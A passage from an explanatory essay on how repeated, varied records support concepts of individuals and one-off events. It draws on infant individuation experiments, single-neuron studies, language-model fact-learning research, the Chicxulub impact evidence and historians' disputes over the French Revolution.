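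In the second experiment, two different toys, such as a yellow duck and a white ball, came out from behind one wide screen, one at a time and on opposite sides. An adult would conclude that there were two toys. The 10-month-olds looked longer at two toys than at one, but so did babies who had not watched any toys come out, because babies generally prefer looking at two things. Sixteen 12-month-olds later saw pairs of familiar objects, such as a bottle and a ball, and overcame this preference.

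| Age | What the babies saw first | Seconds looking at one toy | Seconds looking at two toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | Identical toys that never crossed the gap | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| 10 months | Two different toys, one at a time | 7.3 | 10.3 |
| 10 months | No toys coming out | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| 12 months | Two different toys, one at a time | 8.7 | 7.7 |
| 12 months | No toys coming out | 8.1 | 11.5 |

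The younger babies could tell the duck from the ball. In another experiment, they lost interest when identical ducks kept appearing, but not when a duck and a ball alternated. They also succeeded with a single screen if they had first briefly seen both toys at once. Xu and Carey compare them to someone who passes a leaf on the pavement in the morning and a leaf in roughly the same place later in the day, and doesn't decide whether it is the same leaf.

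For the redundancy criterion, this means that repeated features are not enough. The duck was always yellow and duck-shaped, and the ball was always white and round, so a clustering program would easily have sorted the sightings into two groups. The 10-month-olds noticed the same differences but did not use them to count individuals. They relied on continuous paths through space, as the philosophers Michael Ayers and Rachel Goodman would expect.

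Xu and Carey suggest why features might take longer to become useful. If something is bigger the second time we see it, that is good evidence of two chairs but not of two plants, because plants grow. A learner has to know which features stay the same in things of that kind. People can learn this from other chairs and plants, so repetition across members of a kind may teach them which features to expect one member to keep over time.

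The ability is still limited at 12 months. Lin and colleagues (2024) report that babies of this age don't expect two objects when a small ball and a large ball take turns coming out from behind a screen, or when the two balls have stripes of different colours. The babies seem to need a difference in kind, such as between a ball and a bottle, or at least a much more obvious difference in shape.

Psychologists disagree about what the 10-month-olds' failure means. Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, interpreted it differently and developed an easier task. They used screens of two widths, and only the wider one could hide both objects. If babies look longer when the screen is too narrow, they may have worked out from the objects' features that there are two. FORRT's record of replications lists one attempt to repeat this study, from 2013, with a mixed outcome.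 The researchers who made that attempt saw no sign that the babies used the differences between the objects.

A more radical possibility is that young babies don't represent lasting objects at all. Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer (2020) ask in *Why Not Just Features?* whether babies might instead learn which patterns of features to expect. Such a baby could recognise the family cat and know how to stroke it, but when the cat returned, the baby would register only that there was more cat. Its expectations would capture information that repeats from one sighting to the next, and it would predict well, but it would have no concept of that cat as one continuing animal.

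### Mothers and strangers

People might be a special case, since a baby depends on particular people but not on particular balls. Babies recognise their mother's face, voice and smell from birth. But Xu and Carey warned that a baby reacting differently to its mother and father doesn't prove that it represents them as two individuals. The baby could be responding to two familiar patterns.

Kibbe and Leslie (2019) summarise early work by Luca Bonatti and colleagues, in which 10-month-olds expected two objects when one was a doll's head and the other was not. The infants did not expect two when both were dolls' heads, even though the heads looked different. Infants showed the same pattern with the balls.

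Woo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Social Engagement Leads Infants to Represent People as Individuals*, repeated the task with videos of real people, which babies aged 7 to 10 months watched at home. Two adults of the same race and gender took turns coming out from behind a screen and saying "Hello there!" The screen then lifted to reveal one adult or both. Babies generally prefer looking at two people, so the researchers subtracted each baby's looking time on earlier trials in which nobody had come out.

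In the first experiment, when both adults were there, the 39 babies looked for 5.0 seconds less than in the earlier trials, but when one was missing, they looked for only 2.4 seconds less. So the babies seemed to notice that someone had gone. It made no reliable difference whether one of the adults was the baby's caregiver or both were strangers.

The babies had seen their caregivers for thousands of hours and the strangers for less than about a minute before the first test, yet the strangers were not noticeably harder to keep apart. Long experience may give a baby a richer concept of its mother, but a few short appearances can be enough to begin forming a singular concept of a new person.

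In a second experiment, with 47 babies, all the adults were strangers. When the adults smiled at the camera and spoke warmly, the results were similar to those in the first experiment. When they looked away and spoke in a neutral tone, the babies looked for about the same time whether one or both adults remained. Both kinds of video repeatedly showed a face and played a voice, so if the difference is real, how babies track a person depends partly on whether that person pays attention to them.

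The evidence for that difference is weaker than the title suggests. Woo and colleagues found no reliable difference when they directly compared the friendly and unfriendly conditions in the second experiment. They found one only when they compared the unfriendly strangers with the caregivers from the first experiment, a comparison they had not planned. Earlier studies with still photographs also had mixed results, and in one of them 12-month-olds failed to distinguish a man from a woman.

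### "This is ZAV" and "This is a ZAV"

Language provides another test, because English uses the article "a" to distinguish a kind from an individual. "This is a ZAV" suggests that there may be other zavs, while "This is ZAV" names an individual. Psychologists began using this contrast with toddlers in the 1970s. In the first experiments, the dolls had different hair, so a child who applied "ZAV" to only one doll might have thought it meant "blonde".

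Hall, Lee and Belanger (2001), in *Young Children's Use of Syntactic Cues to Learn Proper Names*, avoided this problem by using toys that looked identical. The experimenter put a toy bear on a table and named it five times, either with "a" or without. She moved it to a new place and put a second bear where the first had been. She then pushed both within reach and asked "Where is ZAV?" or "Where is a ZAV?" Across six experiments, they tested 144 toddlers, using dolls and stuffed animals.

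The 32 children in the first experiment were about 20 months old. They chose only the named toy about equally often whether they had heard a proper name (32 percent of trials) or a common noun (30 percent), and they often grabbed both toys. By 24 months, both boys and girls were significantly more likely to choose the named toy if they had heard a proper name. An easier test, which recorded where infants looked first, showed the effect at 20 months but not at 16.

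As with two identical balls, a child could not tell ZAV from the other bear by examining it. The second bear also stood where ZAV had first stood, so the child could not identify ZAV simply by its original location. To succeed, the child had to follow ZAV's path for a few seconds and attach the name to the object that had travelled along it.

Children may understand some names much earlier. Campbell and Hall (2022), in *The scope of infants' early object word extensions*, investigated whether babies apply their first words only to individuals or to whole categories. When 6-month-olds heard "mommy", they looked more at a photograph of their own mother than at one of another female relative, such as a grandmother or aunt. However, a baby could do this by linking the word to a familiar face, while the toddlers in the ZAV experiments couldn't use appearance.

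Together, the studies suggest that redundancy helps more to fill in a concept of an individual than to create it. A child can start forming the concept after very little exposure, by tracking the person's path and perhaps attaching a name. Repeated encounters then add a face, a voice and habits, which let the child recognise the person when there is no continuous path to follow.

### Cells that respond to Halle Berry

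Many different signs can remind an adult of the same person. In *Invariant Visual Representation by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2005), Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported a possible basis for this in single brain cells. They recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, in eight epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to help surgeons find the source of their seizures.

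The team recorded 993 units, each a single cell or a small group of cells that the electrode couldn't separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to different pictures of the same person, landmark, animal or object. One unit fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in a Catwoman mask, and her written name.

A photograph of Berry and the letters of her name have no visual features in common, so the cell can't have been responding to a visual feature that repeats across pictures. If we treat the different records of Berry as the parts, each part alone identifies her, as the strong redundancy condition requires. But this is true only for someone who has already learned that the name and the face belong to the same person.

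A cell that responds to Halle Berry probably responds to other things too. One unit in the study fired for both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, who acted together in the television series *Friends*. Patients saw only about a hundred different pictures in a session, so the researchers could not test how the cells responded to most people the patients knew. Stephen Waydo and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a typical cell in this region responds to roughly half a percent of the things a person could see. For someone who can recognise 10,000 individuals and objects, that would be about 50. A particular person would then correspond to a combination of cells rather than to a single one.

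In a 2015 study, Matias Ison, Quian Quiroga and Itzhak Fried tested how flexible these responses are by showing patients composite pictures of a person at an unrelated place, such as a landmark. Many cells that had responded to only the person or only the place began responding to the other within a few trials. These cells can therefore come to signal an association with someone as well as that person's identity.

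Doris Dijksterhuis and colleagues found in 2024 that cells that respond to a particular person can also respond to a pronoun such as "he" when it refers to that person. The word "he" contains almost no information about who is meant, so the reader has to work that out from the rest of the sentence. In 2025, Hernan Rey and colleagues tested whether the cells also encode what is happening. Patients learned two different stories about the same person or place, and 97 percent of the cells that responded to that person or place responded the same way in both.

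We would expect this stability from a latent that explains what several records share, because the responses depend on who the story is about and hardly at all on the other details. The stability doesn't show how much repetition the brain needed to build the representation, because nobody knows how many times the patients had seen Halle Berry or read her name before the recordings.

### Counting documents about Dante

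Researchers can count how often something appears in a language model's training text if its developers publish that text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used such counts to measure how the accuracy of a model's answers depends on repetition. They used software to identify the people, places and things in 2.1 terabytes of text. For the question of which city the poet Dante was born in, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

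They did the same for thousands of trivia questions and compared the counts with the answers of several models. The largest, BLOOM-176B, answered about 25 percent of the questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000. Each tenfold increase in documents added about ten percentage points on average. BLOOM dates from 2022, so these percentages are no guide to what current models can do, but they show the dependence on repetition that matters here.

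Questions about rare facts do not seem to be inherently harder, since people who could read the relevant text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The team also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) twice, once on a full collection of text and once after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on the sampled questions that originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that those documents caused the first model's higher accuracy.

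The counts are approximate. When the researchers read a sample of 300 documents counted as relevant, 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent contained some of it. Ten counted documents may therefore include only three or four that give the answer.

When Dante and Florence rarely appear in the same document, the number of documents that mention Dante no longer predicts whether the model will know he was born there. A model can have read a great deal about a person and still lack a particular fact. Repetition seems to help a model learn each fact separately, so asking how many documents it needs to learn a person is misleading.

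Kandpal and colleagues also extrapolated from the trend for BLOOM models, and estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as the largest BLOOM model, to be competitive on rare facts. Letting a model look up a relevant document worked much better. With lookup, even one good record can be enough if the search finds it. Researchers are still studying the problem, and *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) covers its mechanisms and possible interventions.

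A larger and more varied collection of text would help less than one might expect, because mostly the same facts are rare in different collections. The researchers counted the documents relevant to the same questions in five collections, which different groups had compiled in different ways. The rank correlations between the collections' counts were 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean exactly the same order.

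This is presumably because writers everywhere choose the same subjects. The number of documents about a person mostly reflects how interesting others have found them. A baker nobody has written about is as much a distinct individual as Dante, and her customers recognise her easily. The long tail in these experiments is therefore a property of written records, and it doesn't show that people who meet an obscure person get less redundant information about them.

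### One biography or five

A famous person's documents are both more numerous and more varied than an obscure person's, so document counts mix the two. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, separated number from variety by inventing 100,000 people. Each had a unique name and six attributes: a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and the employer's city. A program turned these into a six-sentence biography, choosing from about 50 ways to express each attribute. One invented person, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, studied communications and worked for Meta.

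The researchers trained small language models from scratch on the biographies of all 100,000 people. They then trained the models on questions and answers about half of the people, to teach them how to answer, and tested them on the other half. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Text about each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five biographies with different wording but the same order | 41% |
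| Five biographies with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

Five varied records of each person helped far more than repeating a single record. A larger model trained 1,350 times on each person's only biography could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly, but it still answered almost none of the questions about the second half of the people correctly.

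Natural latents offer an explanation if we treat each invented person's biographies as the parts. Choosing the person's attributes takes about 47 bits, including 16 for the birth date. The employer's city adds nothing because the employer determines it. Choosing the wording of the six sentences takes about 34 more bits, and choosing their order takes between 9 and 10.

When the wording and order vary, a reader can learn all 47 bits about Anya from any one of her biographies. Once the reader knows them, seeing how one biography is phrased doesn't help predict how another is phrased, because the program chose each phrasing at random. Anya's attributes are therefore an exact natural latent across her biographies, apart from small details such as the choice of pronoun.

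If a learner sees 1,350 copies of one biography, the wording repeats as reliably as the facts. The natural latent across the copies is the entire text, which takes about 81 bits. Anya's attributes alone satisfy redundancy but fail mediation, since they don't explain why every copy uses the same phrases. From the copies alone, a learner can't distinguish what is true of Anya from how somebody chose to write about her.

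To find out where the models had stored the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict the attributes from a model's internal activity at different points in a biography. After training on one biography per person, the classifier could predict Anya's employer only about 2 percent of the time until the word just before the employer's name, when it reached almost 100 percent. The model had apparently linked the employer to the whole preceding passage, as if anyone born on that date who went to that university must work for Meta. After varied training, the model had linked all six attributes to Anya's name, so the classifier could predict them almost perfectly before the biography had mentioned any of them.

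These results are the clearest evidence that varied records of one person help a learner form a singular concept, as varied instances help it form a concept of a kind. Reading several accounts of Anya helps a model separate facts about her from features of a single account, much as seeing many dogs helps a learner separate what is true of dogs from what is true of one dog. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which uses a similar set of invented people, also treats varied text as crucial for acquiring knowledge rather than just memorising the text.

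### Other ways to answer correctly

The natural latents explanation doesn't fit every row of the table. Biographies that keep the same sentences in different orders still share their wording, so their natural latent includes 34 bits that have nothing to do with the person. It doesn't include those bits when the wording varies and the order is fixed. New wording should therefore help more than a new order, but the result was 41 percent with new wording and 70 percent with a new order.

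This is probably because these models process text from left to right. If the birth date always comes before the university, a model can use the date to predict the university without using the name. Shuffling the sentences breaks this link, even when their wording stays the same. The information a learner extracts therefore depends on how it learns as well as on what the records share.

Two other experiments support the same point. In one, the researchers mixed the questions and answers about half of the people into the training text from the start. The models then answered 86.6 percent of questions about the other half correctly, even though they had seen only one biography of each person. In the other, models that read in both directions and learn by filling in missing words did badly on most attributes, even when trained on varied biographies. The records and the latent across them were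 the same in both cases, but the scores were very different.

Accurate recall therefore doesn't prove that a model has found a natural latent, nor does poor recall show that none exists, because a test score only measures whether the model can produce a fact when asked in a certain way. A researcher who wanted to show that the model's internal variable is natural would also have to check that it leaves out the wording of particular records and accounts for everything else they share. The classifiers come closer to this test because they show which words the facts depend on, but they cover only the six attributes.

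The experiments also give every invented person a unique full name, so a model never has to work out whether two biographies are about the same person. Real people share names, change them and appear under nicknames. The software that Kandpal and colleagues used to identify Dante sometimes confuses one person or place with another, which is another form of the problem of telling puppies or identical balls apart.

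Varied text about some people can also help a language model answer questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, to a training set in which everyone else had only one. They trained the model to answer questions about the celebrities and tested it on the others. Accuracy for the others rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, although the text about them had not changed. With more realistic biographies written by another language model, it rose from 10.0 to 76.3 percent. Adding ordinary English text instead of celebrities did not have this effect.

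The model seems to have learned from the celebrities that facts in a biography belong to the named person. It could then apply this to someone with a single biography. This resembles Xu and Carey's suggestion that babies learn which features to rely on for an individual chair or plant from other members of its kind. In both cases, a learner needs fewer records of one individual because it has many records of others. This blurs the contrast between repetition across instances and repetition across records, because a singular concept of Anya may depend on what the learner already knows about people in general.

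### A feature for one bridge

The classifiers in these experiments could find only what researchers had trained them to find. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used a more open-ended method. It breaks a language model's internal activity into millions of components called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. The researchers then look at what activates each feature.

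One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of the bridge, although the researchers had used only text to find the features. This is similar to the brain cell that responded to both Halle Berry's face and her name. When the researchers made the feature very active, the model began to describe itself as the bridge, so the feature affected what the model wrote.

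Whether something had a feature of its own depended partly on how often it appeared in the training text. When the method looked for more features, it found them for rarer things. But the model could contain information about something that had no feature of its own. It could list all of London's boroughs, though the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them, even with the largest set. A model may represent a less common place with a combination of features, as the brain probably represents a person with a combination of cells.

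Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, studied what determines whether a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, answers a question about someone. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they compared questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan and an invented person, Michael Batkin. By default, the model tended to decline to answer. Features for familiar names suppressed this tendency for Jordan but not for Batkin. When the researchers activated those features artificially, the model gave a made-up answer about Batkin.

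The same mechanism can fail without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he had not written. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the default response, but the model didn't have the fact requested. A model can treat a person as familiar because the name appears often in its training text, even when that text doesn't contain the answer.

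## The end-Cretaceous impact and the French Revolution: events that happened once

Unlike the Moon or a person, an event cannot be observed again once it is over. The redundancy criterion can therefore apply to an event only if many records of it can substitute for many instances of a kind.

The asteroid impact at the end of the Cretaceous, the last period of the dinosaurs, is a good first test because its records lie all over the world. The French Revolution is a harder test because historians disagree about when it ended, even though they have abundant records of it.

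### A layer of clay

In the late 1970s the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two colleagues wanted to know how long a thin layer of clay had taken to form. They measured its iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust because most of it sank towards the core as the planet formed. Many asteroids contain far more of it. Their paper, *Extraterrestrial cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary extinction* (1980), reports that iridium rose to about 30 times the background level in Italy, 160 times in Denmark and 20 times in New Zealand. In each place the rise came at exactly the level in the rock where many species of plankton disappeared. The team proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometres across had hit the Earth.

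Geologists later identified a crater 180 to 200 kilometres wide under Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula, near the town of Chicxulub. *The Chicxulub Asteroid Impact and Mass Extinction at the Cretaceous-Paleogene Boundary* (Schulte, Alegret and colleagues, 2010) reports more than 350 sites with a deposit from the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary. *Globally distributed iridium layer preserved within the Chicxulub impact structure* (Goderis, Sato and colleagues, 2021) gives the same figure and dates the boundary to about 66.05 million years ago.

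Besides iridium, the deposits contain spherules (small beads formed from melted rock) and shocked quartz, whose crossing sets of fractures form only under enormous pressure. The table groups the sites by distance, as Schulte and colleagues do.

| Distance from the crater | Typical thickness | What the deposit contains |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 km | 1 m to over 80 m | Broken rock and other debris |
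| 500 to 1,000 km | Centimetres to metres | Spherules in beds that tsunamis and underwater flows laid down |
| 1,000 to 5,000 km | 2 to 10 cm | Spherules, under a layer of 2 to 5 mm rich in iridium and shocked minerals |
| Over 5,000 km | 2 to 5 mm | Red clay with iridium, shocked minerals and spherules |

### What one site reveals

We can treat the deposit at each site as one part. A geologist who had only the clay at Caravaca in Spain could tell that something from space had hit the Earth and estimate when from the age of the surrounding rock. The date is highly redundant. Schulte and colleagues report that the ages of melted rock from the crater and of debris from North America agree to within 100,000 years.

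The geologist can also make a rough estimate of the asteroid's size from one site by multiplying the iridium under each square centimetre by the Earth's surface area, then dividing by the concentration of iridium in a typical meteorite. This assumes that the site is typical. According to Goderis and colleagues, the peak concentration is 4.9 to 8.0 parts per billion at Gubbio in Italy and 16.6 to 56 at Caravaca, compared with about 0.04 in ordinary crust. If the layers were equally thick, the highest figure from the two sites would imply an asteroid 11 times as massive as the lowest would. But diameter grows only as the cube root of mass, so the two estimates of the diameter would differ by a factor of about 2.25.

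The location of the impact is harder to recover. A few millimetres of clay suggest that the impact was over 5,000 kilometres away, but don't indicate the direction. If the geologist could convert thickness into an exact distance, the impact would lie somewhere on a circle around the site. A second site would usually narrow this to two points, and a third would pick one of them. As with the Moon's reflectors, three well-spaced sites can together provide information that a single one can't. The conversion also depends on other sites, because people learn how thickness falls with distance by comparing sites.

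Some grains can be traced to Yucatán, but only by someone who knows the rocks there. Schulte and colleagues describe shocked crystals from Haiti and North America that are about 545 million years old, which matches the age of the deep rock under the crater. Similarly, the letters of Halle Berry's name identify her only to people who know whose name it is.

Interpreting shocked quartz also requires outside knowledge. Carol Cleland (2013) notes in *Common cause explanation and the search for a smoking gun* that geologists had previously found quartz fractured in this way only at meteor craters and nuclear explosion sites. They could recognise the traces of this impact because they had studied other impacts, so repetition across instances still contributes to the concept of a unique event.

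Other quantities are not redundant across single sites. In *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction*, Rodiouchkina, Goderis and colleagues combined measurements from the crater and several distant sites to estimate how much sulfur the impact released. They arrived at 67 billion tonnes, give or take 39 billion, about a fifth of earlier estimates.

### Are the sites independent?

The mediation condition requires that once a geologist knows the time, place and size of the impact, the clay in Denmark gives no further help in predicting the clay in New Zealand. This condition nearly holds, because much of the remaining variation comes from local causes, such as currents and the amount of other sediment that settled at the same time. Three sites in Mexico have only 0.8 to 1.0 parts per billion of iridium despite being so near the crater, because waves and collapsing slopes diluted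 the asteroid's dust with other sediment.

Neighbouring sites are an exception, because one tsunami can affect several of them. The solution is to choose sites that are far apart, as with the bits of a gear.

Another exception affects even distant sites. *Ruthenium isotopes show the Chicxulub impactor was a carbonaceous-type asteroid* (2024) reports measurements of ruthenium, another rare metal, from three boundary sites. Paul, in *Dinosaur-killing asteroid likely came from deep space beyond Jupiter*, describes the isotope signatures across the boundary as uniform. Someone who knew only the impact's time, place and size could therefore use the ruthenium signature at one site to predict the signature at another, and mediation would fail.

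Adding the asteroid's composition to the latent fixes this. The ruthenium shows that it was a carbonaceous asteroid, a type that formed beyond Jupiter's orbit. IPGP's *A new isotopic clue reveals the origin of the asteroid* (2026) describes a study of nickel isotopes that narrows this to a subtype called CO. The concept of the impact can grow in this way as researchers find more features that the sites share.

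Distant sites are better evidence of the asteroid's composition than the crater is. The University of Vienna's *Which kind of meteorite wiped out the dinosaurs* explains that the layers around the world contain higher concentrations of material from the asteroid than the crater does. The impact's time, approximate size and composition thus form an approximate natural latent across well-separated sites. The latent also includes the impact's location if each part is a group of sites.

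### One impact or two?

All this assumes that the deposits came from one event, which the geologist Gerta Keller and her colleagues disputed. At some sites in Mexico, thick beds of sand separate the spherules from the iridium above them. Keller's group argued that these beds took a long time to form, so the Chicxulub impact came about 300,000 years before the extinction and a second impact left the iridium. If they were right, geologists had grouped the traces of two events as one, the opposite of the mistake that early Greek observers made about Venus.

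Schulte and colleagues answered that the sand shows signs of rapid deposition and no sign that animals had time to settle on it. If the beds formed in days rather than millennia, the spherules and the iridium can come from the same impact. A million-year record from Gubbio also contains only one iridium peak.

In 2021 Goderis and colleagues added evidence from the crater itself. Four laboratories measured iridium in a core from its inner ring and found a peak of about one part per billion just below the first ordinary limestone. Dust from the impact had circled the Earth and settled back into the crater within a few decades. The evidence for a single impact is now very strong, but geologists had to study how the deposits formed to obtain it, because finding the same substances at many sites would not have been enough.

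### Two causes of one extinction

The extinction is a different event from the impact, and its records have a more complicated explanation. Enormous eruptions in India produced the Deccan Traps, layers of lava kilometres thick in places. Science News' *Dueling dates for a huge eruption reignite the debate over dinosaurs' death* calls the end-Cretaceous extinction the only known mass extinction to coincide with both a giant impact and giant eruptions.

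The eruptions also had worldwide effects. *Deep marine records of Deccan Trap volcanism before the Cretaceous–Paleogene mass extinction* (2024) compiles mercury and osmium measurements from around the world to trace them, and describes how global climate changed before, during and after the extinction. In *Terrestrial evidence for volcanogenic sulfate driven cooling*, O'Connor, Jerrett and colleagues reconstructed air temperatures from ancient plant deposits in the western United States and found long-term warming in roughly the 100,000 years before the extinction.

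A simple model shows what this does to mediation. Suppose the severity of the extinction at each site is the sum of harm from the impact, harm from volcanism and a local effect. The volcanic harm is the same everywhere, and an observer is as uncertain about it as about each local effect. Even if the observer knows the harm from the impact exactly, the severities at two sites will have a correlation of 1/2. If the uncertainties follow bell curves, the sites still share

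−½ × log2(1 − (1/2)²) ≈ 0.21 bits

The total worldwide harm, not the impact alone, therefore mediates between records of the extinction. An observer can estimate this total by averaging many sites, but can't tell from those averages how much each cause contributed. In this model, people can share a concept of the extinction while disagreeing completely about what caused it.

Geologists can use timing to separate the causes, though not easily. Science News Explores' *Study appears to rule out volcanic burps as causing dino die-offs* describes a scenario in which most of the eruptions came several hundred thousand years too early, so the warming had passed before the extinction. *Deccan volcanism contribution to K-Pg mass extinction* (2025) instead puts about 70 percent of the lava before the boundary and argues that gases from the last 300,000 years of those eruptions "set the stage" for the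 extinction.

The rate of release also matters. Schulte and colleagues estimate that the eruptions released 0.05 to 0.5 billion tonnes of sulfur a year. Even by Rodiouchkina and colleagues' lower estimate, the impact released as much sulfur within minutes as the eruptions did in roughly 130 to 1,300 years. This favours the impact as the trigger but doesn't rule out a contribution from volcanism.

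Fossils at a single site can suggest the wrong date for an extinction. Cleland describes how the palaeontologist Peter Ward searched cliffs in northern Spain for ammonites, extinct shelled relatives of squid. The highest one he found was 10 metres below the boundary, which suggested that ammonites had died out tens of thousands of years before the impact. A short way up the coast in France, he found many within a metre of the boundary. Information about the extinction is thus less redundant across sites than information about the impact.

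Mediation still holds for the impact. The eruptions didn't make shocked quartz, and Scientific American's *We Know the Origins of the Asteroid That Killed the Dinosaurs* reports that the ruthenium and iridium did not come from volcanism. So if a geologist already knows about the impact, studying the Deccan lava barely helps them predict how much asteroid dust a site contains.

Researchers are still working out how the impact killed so many species. Riddle (2026), in *Heat-trapping asteroid dust may have incinerated the dinosaurs within hours*, reports a new proposal that debris heated the atmosphere and fine dust trapped the heat. Earlier accounts put more weight on darkness and cold. The layer is much clearer evidence that an impact happened than of what the following days were like.

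### More traces than anyone needs

Cleland uses the impact to defend historical sciences such as geology against the complaint that they can't run experiments on the past. She argues that most events leave many more traces than a scientist needs to infer that the event happened. A volcanic eruption, for example, leaves ash, lava and a crater, and any of a huge number of small selections from these traces would show that the volcano erupted. Geologists can therefore be confident that Yellowstone erupted 2.1 million years ago, although they struggle to predict the next eruption of Vesuvius.

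Following the philosopher David Lewis, Cleland calls this the asymmetry of overdetermination and attributes it to the second law of thermodynamics and the tendency of waves to spread outwards. This asymmetry is very close to the redundancy condition. Her small selections of debris resemble the random 2 percent of a dog's atoms, which require more than weak but less than strong redundancy.

Her argument also has a counterpart to mediation. She relies on Hans Reichenbach's principle of the common cause, which holds that a shared cause best explains an otherwise improbable association. Suppose a local accident puts an iridium peak in a given layer at one site in a hundred. Three distant sites would all have a peak in that layer by coincidence only once in a million cases, whereas a single impact would explain all three. Reichenbach's formal version also requires the traces to be independent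 of one another given the cause, which is the mediation condition.

According to Cleland, historical scientists propose several possible causes and then look for a "smoking gun", a trace that one hypothesis explains better than its rivals. Before 1980, palaeontologists considered disease, a nearby exploding star and many other causes of the extinction. After the iridium was found, impact and volcanism explained more of the evidence than the other hypotheses did, although disease wasn't ruled out. Shocked quartz then favoured impact over volcanism.

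Derek Turner, another philosopher, replied that time destroys traces so thoroughly that the asymmetry loses much of its value. As an example, he said palaeontologists would never know the colours of dinosaurs. But in 2010, researchers worked out the colour patterns of a couple of small feathered dinosaurs from grains of pigment in exceptionally well-preserved fossils. Cleland takes this as a warning not to confuse information that scientists can't yet read with information that no longer exists.

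The example weakens Turner's illustration more than his argument, since most dinosaurs left no such grains. A rough calculation supports his argument. Suppose an event leaves 1,000 traces, and each has an even chance of surviving any period of 10 million years. After 100 million years, only about one will remain. If the event had left a million traces, it would take 200 million years to get down to about one. Leaving a thousand times as many traces only doubles the time for which the event is likely to be recoverable.

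Traces can also disappear together. Cleland points out that if the asteroid had hit deep ocean, the movement of the sea floor would probably have destroyed the crater. Clay in places such as Italy and Denmark could still have survived, because its survival didn't depend on that piece of sea floor. The number of traces therefore matters less than the number of separate ways they could be lost, just as the number of observers matters less than the independence of their errors.

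Turner (2013) accepts in a later response, *Historical geology*, that much of geology fits Cleland's description, but argues that important research in the field doesn't involve looking for a smoking gun. Currie (2021), in *Stepping forwards by looking back*, notes that the wider debate has centred on how much information is lost over geological time and how well scientists can compensate. Under the redundancy criterion, Cleland's and Turner's positions are compatible, because Cleland is right about events as large as the impact and Turner about most of the details and most smaller events.

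### When did the French Revolution end?

Information loss is a much smaller problem for the French Revolution. Newspapers, letters, minutes and diplomats' reports survive in enormous numbers. They show that a crowd stormed the Bastille, a fortress and prison in Paris, on 14 July 1789. Some records omit this. Louis XVI's diary entry for that day is only "Rien" (nothing), because he used the diary mainly to track his hunting. But historians could lose any one archive and still know the date.

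The records don't even establish when the Revolution as a whole ended. The table gives five possible dates.

| End | What ended |
|---|---|
| July 1794 | The radical government of Maximilien Robespierre and his allies |
| November 1799 | Government by elected assemblies without a single ruler |
| 1804 | The republic, when Napoleon became emperor |
| 1815 | The series of European wars that began in 1792 |
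| Around 1880 | The long contest between monarchy and republic |

Leading French historians have set different boundaries for the Revolution. Albert Mathiez's history, from the 1920s, ends with the fall of Robespierre. Georges Lefebvre's continues to Napoleon's coup in 1799. François Furet's, from 1988, runs from 1770 to 1880, by which time the republic was secure.

People at the time disagreed too. In July 1791 the politician Antoine Barnave asked the National Assembly whether it would end the Revolution or start it again. In December 1799 Napoleon and his fellow consuls announced that the Revolution was over.

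It is also unclear what belongs to the Revolution. In 1791 enslaved people rose up in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, and in 1804 it became independent as Haiti. Many older histories of the Revolution have little about this, while more recent ones often treat it as central.

New documents would probably not resolve these disputes, because the disagreement is about how to group events that everyone accepts. Mathiez and Furet could agree about everything that happened from 1789 to 1880 and still give the Revolution different dates. In the dispute over the impact, by contrast, Keller and her critics disagreed about what had happened.

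### Walsh on gathering happenings together

The British philosopher W. H. Walsh thought this kind of grouping was central to historians' work. In *An Introduction to Philosophy of History* (1951) he called it colligation, a word he took from the nineteenth-century philosopher of science William Whewell. To colligate events is to explain each one by showing how it belongs with others in a larger whole.

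Walsh's example is Germany's reoccupation of the Rhineland in 1936. A historian can make sense of it by connecting it with Germany's departure from the League of Nations, its rearmament and its absorption of Austria. All of these were steps in Hitler's policy of German self-assertion and expansion.

This example fits the redundancy criterion well. The policy is a latent, and the separate actions are the parts. A historian can infer something about the policy from any few of the actions, and the policy explains much of why they resemble one another. The fit is not exact, because each success also encouraged the next step.

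The French Revolution followed no such plan. Almost nobody in 1789 intended to abolish the monarchy, let alone make a general emperor. One crisis led to another. The king's attempt to flee in 1791 destroyed much of the remaining trust in him. War with Austria followed in 1792, and military danger helped bring down the monarchy that summer.

The Revolution is therefore more like the chain of copied bits than like Hitler's policy. Each year shares a lot with the next, but 1789 and 1799 share much less, so again no latent spans the whole chain in the strong sense.

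Walsh's idea allows concepts that work in this looser way. Historians can group events because one led to the next or because they all bear on one question, such as who should rule France. But historians can ask many questions about the period, and different questions lead to different groups.

### Danto on descriptions that must wait

Another difficulty concerns the word "began". In *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), the philosopher Arthur Danto discussed what he called narrative sentences, which describe one event by referring to a later one. His best-known example is "The Thirty Years War began in 1618." Nobody could have known this in 1618, because nobody knew how long the war would last.

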